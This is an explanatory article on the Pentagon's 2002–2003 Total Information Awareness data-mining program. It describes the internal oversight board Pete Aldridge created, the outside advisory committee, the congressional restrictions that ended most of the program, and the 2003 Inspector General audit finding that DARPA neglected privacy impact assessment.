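# Pentagon Oversight of Total Information Awareness: The Aldridge Board and the 2003 Inspector General Audit

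## What the program was and who was responsible for it

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research program that ran in 2002 and 2003 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the United States Defense Department that develops new technology. It was meant to help intelligence analysts find signs of terrorist planning in very large amounts of data. Critics feared that the finished software would let the government search the everyday records of ordinary Americans. In February 2003 Pete Aldridge, the under secretary DARPA reported to, announced an internal board of senior officials to supervise the program. Congress ended most of the program that September. In December 2003 the department's Inspector General, its independent auditor and investigator, reported that DARPA should have done more about privacy while developing the software.

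### Purpose and method

TIA grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the hijackers had taken flight training with an interest in level flight but not in takeoff and landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, received foreign deposits in their bank accounts, and left telephone records that connected them. None of these acts was necessarily unlawful, but together they might have aroused suspicion if anyone had connected them in time. John Poindexter, the retired admiral in charge of the work at DARPA, argued in an August 2002 speech that people who plan an attack have to make transactions, and that those transactions leave a signal that software might pick out of the noise.

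DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explains how the program would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine an attack on the United States and reason backwards, first to the preparations and then to the transactions the attackers would have to make, such as buying air tickets to scout a target, paying for specialized training or acquiring materials for a bomb. Analysts would search databases for that pattern and use what they found to form competing hypotheses about what the suspects were planning. Other groups would estimate the possible outcomes, and a decision-maker would receive a set of options with the risks of each. DARPA aimed to produce warnings within an hour of a triggering event and to develop patterns that covered at least 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists.

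DARPA insisted that this meant looking for predicted patterns, not for anything unusual, and that TIA would give the government no new legal access to data. Even if both points were true, there could still be a privacy problem. The databases of interest were mostly in private hands and might have held traces of most Americans' daily lives. While such records stay scattered, they have what DARPA called "practical obscurity", which it conceded TIA's search tools could eliminate.

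### The tools, and the program that joined them

The tools came in three families. One was translation: software to turn foreign speech and text into English that analysts could search quickly.

The second family, data search and pattern recognition, caused most of the alarm. It included Genisys, which would let an analyst query many separate databases as if they were one, and Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, which would find relationships among people, places and organizations in messages and news reports. Another project aimed to distinguish terrorist cells from legitimate groups by their patterns of contact. DARPA also put its privacy research in this family. Genisys Privacy Protection was meant to block unauthorized access to identities and keep an unalterable record of who had viewed which data.

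The third family of tools was for collaboration and decision support. These tools would let analysts in different agencies work on a problem together online, predict how particular terrorist groups might behave, and lay out choices for senior officials.

In the strict sense, TIA was the separate program that would combine these parts into a working prototype and test it with real users, which is why DARPA called it a "program of programs". Some of the parts were much older than TIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a study for Congress updated in March 2003, traced funding for one of the collaboration tools, Project Genoa, back to 1996, whereas TIA itself first received money in fiscal 2003, which began in October 2002. Officials and critics used the name "TIA" for both this program and the whole group, which caused many of the disagreements about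 its size and cost.

### The Army experiments

DARPA tested the assembled network mainly at an operations center of the Army Intelligence and Security Command at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. It installed its software there on a private network running over one of the Pentagon's classified networks, trained working analysts to use it, watched them apply it to real problems and collected their comments. Eight other organizations, including the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, had joined the experiments or planned to. Analysts used the tools, for example, to look for relationships in data from detainees from Afghanistan and to assess intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The Pentagon found the first results "very impressive" but kept the details classified, and DARPA acknowledged that it was only beginning to measure performance.

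These analysts worked with real intelligence, which DARPA said the agencies had obtained legally. Legally obtained intelligence could still include information about Americans. The Congressional Research Service described the Fort Belvoir tests as using data about "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents and certain organizations) that existing rules allowed intelligence agencies to hold. An Army paper that DARPA attached to its report said that a system collecting hundreds of millions of events a day inevitably picks up some such information by accident. But only one of the search tools at the center of the controversy, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, was in use on the network by May 2003, and DARPA said analysts applied it only to foreign intelligence.

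Testing on everyday transactions took place outside the Army and used synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones. DARPA's researchers invented a population of about 10 million people who telephoned each other, traveled and bought things, and generated billions of transactions. They added some innocent behavior that looked suspicious. Teams playing terrorists then planned attacks and worked out which transactions they would need, and the researchers added those to the database. University and commercial contractors tried to pick out the simulated plotters. In May 2003 DARPA had no results to report, but it wrote that there would be no reason to continue if the tools failed even on simulated data.

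It is hard to say whether success on invented data would have carried over to real data. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that real databases are full of errors and that a full test might need real data, which would revive the privacy problem. It also gave an example of false alarms, using assumptions it considered favorable to TIA. Suppose a database of 1,000,000 transactions contains 5,000 that belong to terrorists, and the software correctly flags 30 percent of those but also wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 995,000. Investigators would then have 1,500 real leads and 298,500 false ones, so they would have to check 200 flagged transactions for each real lead. DARPA answered that it would tag suspects only after several successive checks. The 30 percent rates are assumptions and don't measure TIA's accuracy, but the example shows how much would have depended on those later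 checks.

### Who would operate it, and who answered for it

DARPA never planned to run the finished system itself. *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the December audit report by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, explains that DARPA had built technology for others to use since its founding in 1958 and had no operational mission. If TIA worked, DARPA would hand it over to agencies that did have such a mission, a step known in the Pentagon as transition. Aldridge told reporters in November 2002 that the recipients would be the "intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement communities". Paul McHale, the assistant secretary for homeland defense, gave a further reason for the handover when he told a House panel in March 2003 that a capability this intrusive ought to be in civilian hands, subject to the courts and to Congress. By then DARPA had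 held talks with the FBI, but they produced only an unsigned draft agreement.

DARPA expected to have a complete prototype in fiscal 2007 but planned to hand over individual components earlier, as soon as they proved useful. It considered all nine organizations in the experiments possible recipients. Under the Pentagon's plan, each organization would have to conduct its own legal review before using a tool and adopt its own rules against misuse. Much of the responsibility for privacy would therefore have fallen on the organizations using the tools rather than on DARPA.

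TIA was part of the Information Awareness Office, which DARPA had created in January 2002 with Poindexter as its head. The office was one of eight technical offices under DARPA's director, Tony Tether. Tether reported to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, who reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics (the acquisition under secretary). Aldridge held that post, followed by Michael Wynne in an acting capacity. DARPA briefed the acquisition under secretary on TIA at the outset and received approval.

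Poindexter, the first official in this chain who supervised TIA, also seems to have run the program, which would mean that independent supervision began with Tether. DARPA's report reproduces five directives of April 7, 2003, still marked "draft", that told staff and contractors how to handle data. One prohibited everyone working on TIA from collecting data themselves but allowed them to analyze real data during experiments. The directives came from the "TIA Program Manager", and the name at the foot was Poindexter's, as director of the Information Awareness Office.

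### What it cost

Estimates of TIA's cost in late 2002 differed by a factor of more than ten because, as the Congressional Research Service showed, they covered different sets of programs. Aldridge's figure of $10 million for fiscal 2003 covered only the integrating program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, estimated $112 million for the same year, close to the $110.6 million for the eight efforts that DARPA's budget documents tied explicitly to TIA. Press reports mentioned more than $200 million over three years. The Information Awareness Office's whole portfolio, 16 research efforts including the integrating program, came to $137.5 million in DARPA's request for fiscal 2003 and $317 million over the three years from 2001.

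| | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2004 (requested) | Fiscal 2005 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA itself (DARPA, May 2003) | $9.2 million | $20.0 million | $24.5 million |
| All Information Awareness Office programs (Congressional Research Service, March 2003) | $137.5 million | $169.2 million | $170.3 million |

The top row adds up to $53.8 million over three years and leaves out every component program. The Inspector General's auditors used the same figure. Tether told congressional staff in January 2003 that he regarded all the money in Poindexter's office as TIA money, so the program's opponents had some basis for the larger numbers.

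### From outcry to closure

DARPA presented TIA openly during 2002, but the program drew little public reaction until November. On November 14 the *New York Times* printed William Safire's column "You Are a Suspect", and on November 20 Aldridge defended the program at a press conference. Senators began asking for an audit.

On January 23, 2003, the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, to restrict the program. The Pentagon announced its internal oversight board and an outside advisory committee on February 7. Six days later, both houses approved the amendment as part of a large spending bill. The U.S. Senate's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003) had given the administration 60 days to account for TIA, but the final version allowed 90.

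Section 111 of the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 7*, which became law on February 20, set conditions on TIA's funding and use. Research money would stop after 90 days unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence had by then sent Congress a joint report on the program's spending, schedule, likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties. The President could avoid the cutoff by certifying in writing that submitting the report in time was not practicable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. Regardless of the report, no federal agency could deploy TIA or any component of it, or transfer it to another agency, until the Secretary of Defense had notified Congress and Congress had passed a specific authorization and appropriation. Congress exempted lawful military operations abroad and lawful foreign intelligence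 work conducted wholly against people who were not U.S. persons.

Congress had demanded a report from the Pentagon, and research continued in the meantime. The later audit report from the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General wrongly described the law as stopping all funding until the Pentagon could prove that TIA did not violate privacy rights.

The report arrived on May 20, in time to prevent the cutoff. It gave the program a new name, Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old one had given some people the impression that DARPA meant to compile dossiers on citizens. DARPA included a preliminary discussion of the privacy risks, but it had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, and this omission became central to the audit. A privacy impact assessment is a written review, made before an agency builds or buys an information system, of what personal data the system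 will use, what risks this creates and how the agency will reduce them.

In July the Pentagon canceled FutureMAP, a component that would have used trading markets to predict events such as attacks, after Congress and the public had taken notice of it. In Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), Wyden said the discovery of what the magazine called a "terrorist-strike gambling Web site" gave him one more reason to press on. In September, despite the May report, Congress went well beyond his original amendment. Section 8131 of the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, the defense spending law of September 30, prohibited using funds from any act for TIA, under either name, or for its DARPA components.

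Congress made one exception, for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which it described only in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. According to the Inspector General's auditors, Congress also directed DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office and let four research projects continue, three of them originally part of TIA. The auditors began work in January and finished in October, after Congress had cut off most of the program.

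## Setting up the internal oversight board

### The announcement

Aldridge announced the board on February 7, 2003, two weeks after the Senate voted to restrict TIA, at a press briefing mostly about ships, aircraft and the defense budget. According to the briefing transcript, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Programs & Total Information Awareness* (2003), he acknowledged public concern about privacy and said the department would respond by creating two bodies. One was an internal board of senior officials, which he would chair. The other was the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), an outside panel of legal and policy experts that would advise Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

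Aldridge listed seven other members of the internal board by office. They were the under secretaries for policy and for personnel and readiness; the assistant secretaries for command, control, communications and intelligence, for legislative affairs and for public affairs; the General Counsel (the department's chief lawyer); and the assistant to the secretary for intelligence oversight. Two of the eight members dealt with Congress and the press. The list included nobody from the Defense Privacy Office, which the Inspector General's auditors later consulted.

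Aldridge told a reporter that the reforms would not reduce TIA's size or scope, and he called the board "one more checkpoint" to make sure that things were going right. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Panels Named to Oversee Data-Search Project* reported that critics objected to Poindexter because he had been convicted of deceiving Congress in the Reagan-era Iran-Contra scandal. The conviction was overturned on the grounds that it involved improper use of testimony he had given under immunity. When reporters asked about Poindexter, Aldridge said he did not want to "get into personalities", but he confirmed that Poindexter was still in charge and said he was not suggesting any changes.

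Some of Aldridge's other answers suggest that he did not know TIA in much detail, although he was about to chair the board that would judge it. A reporter cited a 2002 study, "Security With Privacy", which had identified programs in three DARPA offices that might use data from government and private databases. Aldridge replied that he was not familiar with the study and that TIA was the only project he knew of that had raised privacy concerns. Michael Wynne, then his principal deputy, had not read the study either. Aldridge was responsible for all the department's weapons programs and could hardly have known every study, but this appears to be the one that the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General later listed among DARPA's own efforts to protect privacy. He also could not say which TIA contracts DARPA had awarded.

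### Three versions of the board's task

In a press release the same day, *Total Information Awareness (TIA) Update* (2003), the Department of Defense gave the board a task that began roughly where research ended. DARPA described a wider task in its May report to Congress, and the Inspector General's auditors gave a third description in December.

| | The board's task | Its members |
|---|---|---|
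| February 2003, Department of Defense | Monitor how tools move into real-world use; set policies for using them inside the department; set protocols for transferring them outside it | Senior Defense Department officials |
| May 2003, DARPA | Monitor how tools are developed and prepared for real-world use; set policies for testing them; examine them against privacy law and recommend changes to DARPA | Senior officials of the Defense Department and the intelligence community |
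| December 2003, Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General | Set policies for TIA and related technologies; set protocols for transferring them outside the department | DARPA and Defense Department officials |

The most important difference between the February and May accounts is whether the board supervised the research or only what happened to the finished tools. DARPA wrote as if Rumsfeld had given the board the wider task when he established it in February. The February release offers a little support for this, since it said that both boards would work with DARPA as it continued its research. But the specific duties it listed for the internal board all concerned the use and transfer of tools. Testing policies and recommendations to DARPA appeared only in May, after Congress had demanded an account of the program's effect on privacy.

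The December description again left out both duties. The auditors may have summarized the original announcement, or the board may never have taken on the wider role. None of the three documents includes a charter for the board, which might have settled the question.

The board's membership is just as unclear. Aldridge's list included nobody from DARPA or from outside the Defense Department. The board may have gained members from the intelligence agencies by May, or DARPA may have been referring loosely to the assistant secretary who handled intelligence. The auditors' mention of DARPA officials is more troubling because, if those officials were full members, the board included some of the people it was supposed to supervise. They may have attended only to brief the others, but the auditors did not say so.

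### Whether the design could work

Aldridge, who chaired the board, had approved TIA at the outset as under secretary and later defended it in public. If the board had concluded that DARPA should never have started the work without a privacy plan, it would have been criticizing his decision.

Still, one argument for putting Aldridge in charge was that DARPA answered to him, so he could order its director to carry out the board's decisions. An independent chairman would have had to persuade someone else to give the order. The other seven members he named also came from outside his acquisition organization, and the General Counsel and the intelligence oversight official had professional reasons to raise objections. How much this helped would have depended on whether the members could outvote him or take a dispute to Rumsfeld, which neither Aldridge nor the press release specified.

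It is also doubtful that the February task covered the Army's experiments with real intelligence, which were already under way. DARPA had planned to deploy a first prototype in the last three months of 2002 and to apply the technology to "real-world problems" from fiscal 2003.

The board was to set policies for "use within DoD", but it seems to have had no clear duty to supervise the experiments with Army analysts, the one setting in which TIA's tools were handling real records. DARPA classified the experiments as research, and the Department of Defense's February release described TIA as "still only a concept". Officials who saw the program that way presumably thought of use as something in the future. One could argue that the experiments already counted as use, since the analysts worked for the department and were applying the tools to real problems, but this reading seems less natural.

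Waiting for a formal handover would have been risky because DARPA intended to leave working prototypes with the analysts so that their agencies could move quickly to operational use. An experiment could therefore have become routine use without an obvious point for the board to intervene. The May description addressed this in writing by adding policies for testing, but the experiments had already been running for months.

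### The outside committee

The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC) was in a better position to be critical. Its final report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004), attributed the committee's creation to the escalating debate over TIA. Its chairman was Newton Minow, who had headed the Federal Communications Commission under President Kennedy. The other six members announced in February included the First Amendment lawyer Floyd Abrams, former attorney general Griffin Bell and former White House counsel Lloyd Cutler. Government Executive's *Defense establishes Total Information Awareness oversight panels* noted that many of the members were prominent Democrats, which was unusual for a panel serving a Republican administration. An eighth member, John Marsh, joined later.

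The committee's subject was also broader than that of the internal board, which, as its name implied, was mainly concerned with TIA. In its March notice, *Establishment of the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee* (2003), the Department of Defense asked for advice on the legal and policy questions raised by searching data for patterns in counterterrorism and counterintelligence work generally. This gave the committee a reason to continue when Congress ended most of TIA. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon panelists want to study entire privacy 'iceberg'* (2003), Rumsfeld told the members to keep holding hearings and to report on privacy and data mining.

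Because TAPAC was a federal advisory committee, the law required it to work largely in the open. Aldridge said some meetings would be public, except where they involved classified information, and that people could address the members. The Department of Defense (2003) gave public notice of an open meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on September 29 and 30. The members heard more than 60 witnesses from government, industry, universities and advocacy groups, according to Nextgov's *Defense committee urges data mining framework* (2004), and published their conclusions. Aldridge announced no public meetings or reports for the internal board.

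The committee had weaknesses of its own. When a reporter asked whether the department had sought members from privacy groups, especially those with serious reservations about TIA, Aldridge said no. He explained that the department had chosen people with the necessary expertise and that the committee might invite such groups to give their views. That would still leave the groups no part in drafting the recommendations. The committee's official contact, Lisa Davis, worked in the acquisition under secretary's office and later served as the committee's executive director. TAPAC thus depended for staff on the office that had approved TIA and chaired the internal board, although this does not show that Davis influenced its conclusions.

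Neither TAPAC nor the internal board could have stopped TIA by itself. When a reporter asked whether TAPAC's recommendations would be binding, Aldridge answered that the committee was advisory to the Secretary of Defense. The internal board had more formal authority because it was to set policies for the department's own use of the tools and, under the May description, for testing them. But it could only recommend changes to DARPA's program. Aldridge could order the changes it recommended, but he already had that power as under secretary.

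### The boards and Congress

The Pentagon hoped the two bodies would persuade Congress to soften the Wyden amendment, which the House and Senate were then negotiating. Aldridge told reporters that officials had briefed Wyden on the idea and could probably reach a compromise "acceptable to us". Route Fifty's *Data mining project gets two oversight panels*, published the same day, described the internal board as an attempt to avert calls for congressional oversight.

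Wynne said the amendment would simply require more reporting to Congress and that TIA did not merit "that kind of day-to-day oversight". He said the Pentagon was already creating the kind of oversight Congress had wanted, with one board inside the department and another outside it.

This argument was weak even on its own terms. Wynne admitted that he had seen many versions of the amendment, but the Senate's version also threatened to cut off research money and let Congress block deployment, which an internal board and an advisory committee could not do. Both bodies also depended on the department that wanted to continue the program, so they could offer advice and administrative control but could not replace a decision by another branch of government.

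On the day of the announcement, the ACLU (2003), a civil liberties organization that opposed TIA, welcomed the outside committee and said the Pentagon should have created one long before. But it argued that Congress had never authorized TIA and that elected officials had to examine a domestic surveillance program of this size before it went ahead. The ACLU did not discuss the internal board in its statement.

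Congress kept the amendment, and negotiators changed it only by extending the deadline for the administration's report, according to Route Fifty's *Congress will watch TIA watch for terrorists* (2003). The board could still write protocols for transferring TIA's tools to other agencies, but Congress would now decide whether to transfer them.

### What the board is known to have done

The board first met in February 2003, as Aldridge had promised. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General gave no date for any other meeting, and neither its audit report nor DARPA's May report contains minutes, an account of a later meeting or a decision by the board.

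Officials introduced some safeguards that spring, but it is hard to connect them to the board. The most substantial came from the General Counsel. According to DARPA, by May 20 he had ordered every operational unit in the department that hosted TIA tools to prepare a legal review of its relationship with TIA and of the intelligence program to which it would apply the tools. He also advised putting each relationship in a written agreement so that both sides understood it. Agreements with organizations outside the department would require them to conduct similar reviews. The lawyer for the Director of Central Intelligence was taking comparable steps for the intelligence agencies.

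This addressed a problem, because the risk to privacy depended on which data a unit searched and under what rules. It also let the organizations that wanted the tools make the first judgment. The General Counsel sat on the board and may have issued the order after discussing the matter there, but DARPA credited it to him alone.

Poindexter's draft directives of April 7 contained related rules. A partner agency's lawyers would have to review the proposed arrangement and send a copy of their review to the General Counsel's office. The parties also had to sign an agreement before DARPA transferred any technology. Staff and contractors supporting the test sites would receive annual training in the rules on intelligence oversight. Another directive restricted the distribution of synthetic data, in case an invented person resembled a real one. These precautions were sensible, but Poindexter directed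 the office under supervision, and he had issued the rules himself and put his own deputy in charge of administering them.

The board soon lost its first chairman. Nextgov's *DOD acquisition chief retiring* (2003) reported that Aldridge had announced on March 31 that he would retire on May 23. He officially left on May 27, less than four months after creating the board and a week after the report to Congress. Wynne became acting under secretary and presumably took over the board, since the chairmanship went with the office.

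At TAPAC's first public meeting in June, Wynne was much more critical of DARPA than he had been in February. Nextgov's *Oversight bringing TIA into check* reported that he acknowledged DARPA had planned poorly for the privacy and civil liberties concerns TIA created. He called its staff visionaries but said that in this case "the vision exceeded their grasp" and the marketing had got ahead of the program. Most were engineers with little experience writing privacy procedures, and they had relied on what they considered standard knowledge when they needed written rules. Wynne said that written procedures now existed for any agency wanting to use information gathered through TIA, and that oversight by Congress and the two boards had brought the program back into line.

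Wynne's remarks are the best evidence that the internal board had some effect, but he was by then the official responsible for it. Nextgov's account does not identify who wrote the procedures, so he may have meant the General Counsel's requirements or Poindexter's directives rather than anything the board produced.

Jerry Berman, director of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group that had opposed TIA, told the same meeting that he could support continuing the program only on certain conditions, including that an oversight board monitor DARPA's research protocols. DARPA had told Congress a month earlier that the internal board would set policies for testing, so Berman either did not know this or did not think it was enough.

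The Inspector General's auditors were well placed to learn what the board had done because they interviewed officials in the offices of the acquisition under secretary, the General Counsel and the assistant for intelligence oversight, all of which had seats on it. In their December report, they counted five TAPAC meetings over the past year but mentioned only the first meeting of the internal board.

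## Carrying out the audit and reaching its finding

### The senators' requests

The audit began with a letter that Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, sent to Inspector General Joseph Schmitz on November 22, 2002, two days after Aldridge defended TIA at his press conference. Grassley's office released the text that day as *Grassley Requests Information on Defense Total Information Awareness Program* (2002). Grassley asked six questions: what law authorized TIA, what its scope was, why it had received funding, how the Pentagon had chosen Poindexter to run it, how far DARPA had coordinated with federal law enforcement, and what protected civil liberties. He also asked for a review of Poindexter's consulting contract.

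He had two main complaints. He could not understand why the Defense Department was paying for research on domestic law enforcement, and he objected that, according to news reports, nobody had consulted the Justice Department or the FBI about it. If DARPA had consulted them, it would have resolved the second complaint but strengthened the first.

Senators Chuck Hagel and Bill Nelson also sent letters. Nelson, a Florida Democrat, had already raised the subject in a Senate speech on November 18, and Salon (2002) reported his concern that the homeland security bill might be used to advance TIA's goals. Tether later said all three senators were worried that DARPA was developing a system for domestic law enforcement, which was not its job.

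Schmitz answered Grassley in January 2003. According to Government Executive's *FBI, Defense in talks about controversial surveillance technology*, he disclosed that DARPA had been in touch with several agencies, including a Justice Department task force that tracked and deported foreigners suspected of terrorism. He also wrote that the FBI and DARPA were preparing a written agreement that might let the bureau experiment with TIA later. The Associated Press (2003) reported that he promised an audit to help the Pentagon develop privacy safeguards that did not yet exist.

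An FBI spokesman denied that the bureau was working on any such agreement and said the talks had concerned emerging technologies. But DARPA had an unsigned draft agreement by March, so Schmitz's version seems closer to the truth. Grassley said the disclosure contradicted earlier statements by the Justice Department and asked Attorney General John Ashcroft for a full account.

On January 17 Grassley told the U.S. Senate that the Inspector General had ordered a formal audit. He also submitted an amendment that would have limited TIA to foreign intelligence and required every TIA contract and grant to include controls enforcing that limit. He eventually backed Wyden's amendment, as he explained to his constituents in *Pentagon Snoops Need Congressional Leash*. Wyden's text did not mention contracts, but the auditors took up a question very similar to the one Grassley's amendment had raised about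 them.

### What the auditors examined

A team from the Inspector General's contract management directorate conducted the audit between January and October 2003. It set out to assess whether DARPA had put proper controls into TIA's development contracts, so that the technology would be properly managed once an agency was using it. This objective was much narrower than Grassley's six questions. The main text of the audit report does not mention Poindexter, for example, or address the senators' individual questions, which Schmitz took up in letters that the auditors attached.

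The team visited DARPA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and interviewed staff of the Information Awareness Office and DARPA's contracting office. It also interviewed officials from the Defense Privacy Office and from the offices responsible for homeland defense, intelligence oversight, legal advice and acquisition. It reviewed privacy laws and regulations, DARPA's invitation to contractors, three development contracts and one "other transaction agreement", a more flexible deal outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. It also read the 2002 privacy study that DARPA had commissioned and the statements of work for four projects on privacy safeguards.

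This was a reasonable way to find out what DARPA had planned and what it had asked contractors to deliver, but not how analysts were using the tools. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General listed no visit to the Army experiment site at Fort Belvoir and no interviews with the analysts there. It also stated that the team used no computer-processed data, which suggests nobody checked database contents or search records. The auditors did not review DARPA's management control program, its system for checking its own operations, because they were responding to requests from Congress.

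### The finding and its causes

Government auditors normally build a finding from four parts: the standard they apply, the condition they find, its causes and its effect. Here the standard was "best business practice", by which the auditors meant carrying out a privacy impact assessment while developing a system. The condition was that DARPA "could have better addressed the sensitivity of the technology" to reduce the possibility of government abuse and to help the technology move successfully into real use.

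This wording is milder than some accounts of it. Nextgov's headline, *DARPA ignored privacy concerns* (2003), overstated the finding, since the auditors described several privacy projects that DARPA was funding. *The Safeguards Needed for Government Data Mining* (Ramasastry, 2004), a legal commentary, came closer in saying that DARPA had not adequately considered the privacy concerns.

The auditors gave four causes. The first, that DARPA had not performed a privacy impact assessment, explains little because the auditors were also judging DARPA by whether it had done one. The other three better explain why nobody at DARPA or above it had asked for an assessment.

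The auditors found that the acquisition under secretary, Aldridge, "initially provided limited oversight". He approved TIA after a briefing without requiring DARPA to involve the department's experts on policy, privacy and law. According to the auditors, he and DARPA took specific action on privacy only after Congress and the public began asking questions. This finding is easy to believe, given how little Aldridge seemed to know about TIA's contracts in February 2003. It also shifts some of the blame from DARPA to Aldridge, who chaired the internal oversight board.

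Another cause was that DARPA's engineers habitually concentrated on new technology and left policies, procedures and legal questions to others. The auditors found that DARPA had not included representatives of the department's privacy, policy and legal offices in the TIA experiments, and they reproduced one of DARPA's own briefing charts as evidence. DARPA had told Congress in May that it wanted people from intelligence, operations and policy to work together through TIA, so the absence of policy officials was a weakness even by DARPA's own account.

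The last cause was DARPA's position that it was not responsible for planning for privacy in real use, because its research used synthetic data or information from normal intelligence channels. This argument is weak because testing software on harmless or lawfully held data does not show what the finished version will do with other data. The auditors pointed out that TIA's tools would raise the risk to privacy when they combined information from different sources and made it available for purposes other than the original one.

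DARPA could have made a better case by stressing that it would never operate TIA. Only the agencies receiving the tools would know which databases they meant to search and under what legal authority, and the Pentagon was already asking them for legal reviews. But by the time an agency reviewed a tool, DARPA would have made most of the design choices.

### The predicted cost

As a result, according to the auditors, the department risked spending money on systems that it could not deploy or fully use "without costly revisions and retrofits". Privacy rules can affect the basic design of software. Suppose DARPA built a search tool that showed analysts every name it found, and the FBI's lawyers later decided that agents could see names only with court approval. Developers would then have to change how the tool stored and displayed identities, and test it again. Planning for this at the start would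 probably have been cheaper.

The auditors gave no estimate of the cost and no example of a TIA component that needed such changes, but they mentioned CAPPS II, a planned system for checking airline passengers against government and commercial databases. After criticism from Congress, the responsible agency narrowed its use of passenger information and limited how long it would keep the data. Congress still withheld funding until its own auditors had completed a review.

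TIA's funding ended before anyone had to pay for retrofits. Nextgov reported that at a TAPAC meeting on September 30, researchers who had worked on the program said it had ended early largely because DARPA had not explained its uses and safeguards better. A published assessment might have helped explain them. But it would also have had to describe TIA's possible use by domestic law enforcement, which worried people most, so it might not have saved the program.

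### Why the standard was not law

The obvious legal standard was the E-Government Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-347*, 2002), which the President signed on December 17, 2002, after work on TIA had begun. Section 208 requires agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information that could identify a person. A senior information official must review the assessment, and the agency should publish it if practicable.

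Congress put this requirement in Title II of the act, and section 202(i) exempts "national security systems" from nearly all of that title. That term covers federal information systems whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities. The auditors accepted that TIA did not need an assessment while DARPA was developing and testing it with intelligence and synthetic data.

The auditors argued that DARPA should have done a privacy impact assessment anyway because it expected law enforcement agencies to use TIA. Aldridge and McHale had both said publicly that such agencies might receive it, and a diagram reproduced in the audit, "TIA Vision Overview", showed law enforcement alongside the defense and foreign intelligence community. A police version might well have fallen outside the exemption, so it made sense to find out early what the law would require.

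They also argued that DARPA could not safely wait until development was over to address privacy, because it was developing TIA and moving it into an operational setting at the same time. This seems to be sound management reasoning, but it does not create a legal duty. The organizations testing the tools were mostly military and intelligence bodies, whose systems the exemption would usually cover.

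The practice of assessing privacy risks predated the audit. The President's budget for fiscal 2001 had announced an initiative to make privacy assessments a regular part of developing government computer systems. A council of federal chief information officers had endorsed the Internal Revenue Service's model, in which a system's owner and developers identify and resolve privacy risks together, and the service's privacy advocate must approve the result.

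One could object that the tax service knows what records it holds, whereas DARPA did not know which databases the eventual users would connect. The White House's Office of Management and Budget addressed this objection in its guidance on assessments, but the auditors seem to have missed that guidance. They wrote in December 2003 that the office had not yet issued any guidance and that the legal requirement would take effect once it did.

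That was true for most of the audit. Route Fifty's *OMB developing rules for IT privacy assessments* (2003) reported in June that the office planned to issue the rules by late summer. The office's director, Joshua Bolten, sent them to agencies on September 26 as memorandum M-03-22, *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (2003). The Office of Management and Budget announced them four days later in a press release, *Bush Administration Ramps Up Federal E-Disclosure Requirements* (2003). The audit report came out on December 12, eleven weeks after the memorandum, so its statement was out of date.

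The mistake did not change the legal conclusion, because Bolten confirmed the exemption for national security systems, but it deprived the auditors of some useful support. Bolten told agencies to start an assessment when they began developing a system, cover the uses and risks they knew about, and update it if necessary before deployment. DARPA could have done the same without knowing every future database. Bolten also said that some changes could require a new assessment, such as an agency using new database technology to access several stores of data, which resembles what Genisys was supposed to do.

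Even without the exemption, DARPA might have been able to argue that its work with synthetic data needed no assessment. Bolten did not require one for developing systems that used non-identifiable information for a limited purpose, as long as they did not draw identifiable information from other databases. That might have covered the simulated population, but it would be harder to apply to the Army's experiments with real intelligence.

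### Privacy in the contracts and in DARPA's research

On their original question about contracts, the auditors found that none of the three development contracts required the contractor to deliver anything that addressed privacy. The other transaction agreement included one such item, a subcontractor's support for "Privacy Protection for Integrated Intelligence Operations".

DARPA had also left out the standard federal contract clauses on privacy. Contracting officers must include these when a contractor designs, develops or operates a "system of records" on individuals for an agency, meaning roughly a set of records that the agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. DARPA officials said the clauses were unnecessary because the program used synthetic data or legally obtained information. This is convincing for synthetic data, because invented people have no rights under the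 Privacy Act, but obtaining real information legally does not by itself make the clauses unnecessary. The auditors did not say whether they accepted the argument. The clauses did not apply to the other transaction agreement.

Outside these contracts, DARPA was paying for a fair amount of work on privacy. Besides its access controls and viewing records, Genisys Privacy Protection was developing "inference control", meant to stop someone from combining the results of several permitted searches to work out a hidden identity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, was looking for forms of oversight and legal protection that might permit some searches for patterns. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies was reviewing which databases were available and whether the government should have access to them. The Arlington Institute was advising DARPA on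 the public's privacy concerns and on communication.

The 2002 study had concluded that existing technology could limit the exposure of individuals during surveillance. For example, it could hide people's identities during searches of millions of records and log who had looked at the data. But the study did not evaluate any particular DARPA program or recommend policies.

The auditors judged these efforts less comprehensive than an assessment, which seems fair. A technique for hiding names is useful only if someone decides when the software must hide them and who may reveal them. An assessment could have turned the separate projects into requirements for TIA's developers. Still, the research shows that DARPA took at least the technical side of privacy seriously before the audit began.

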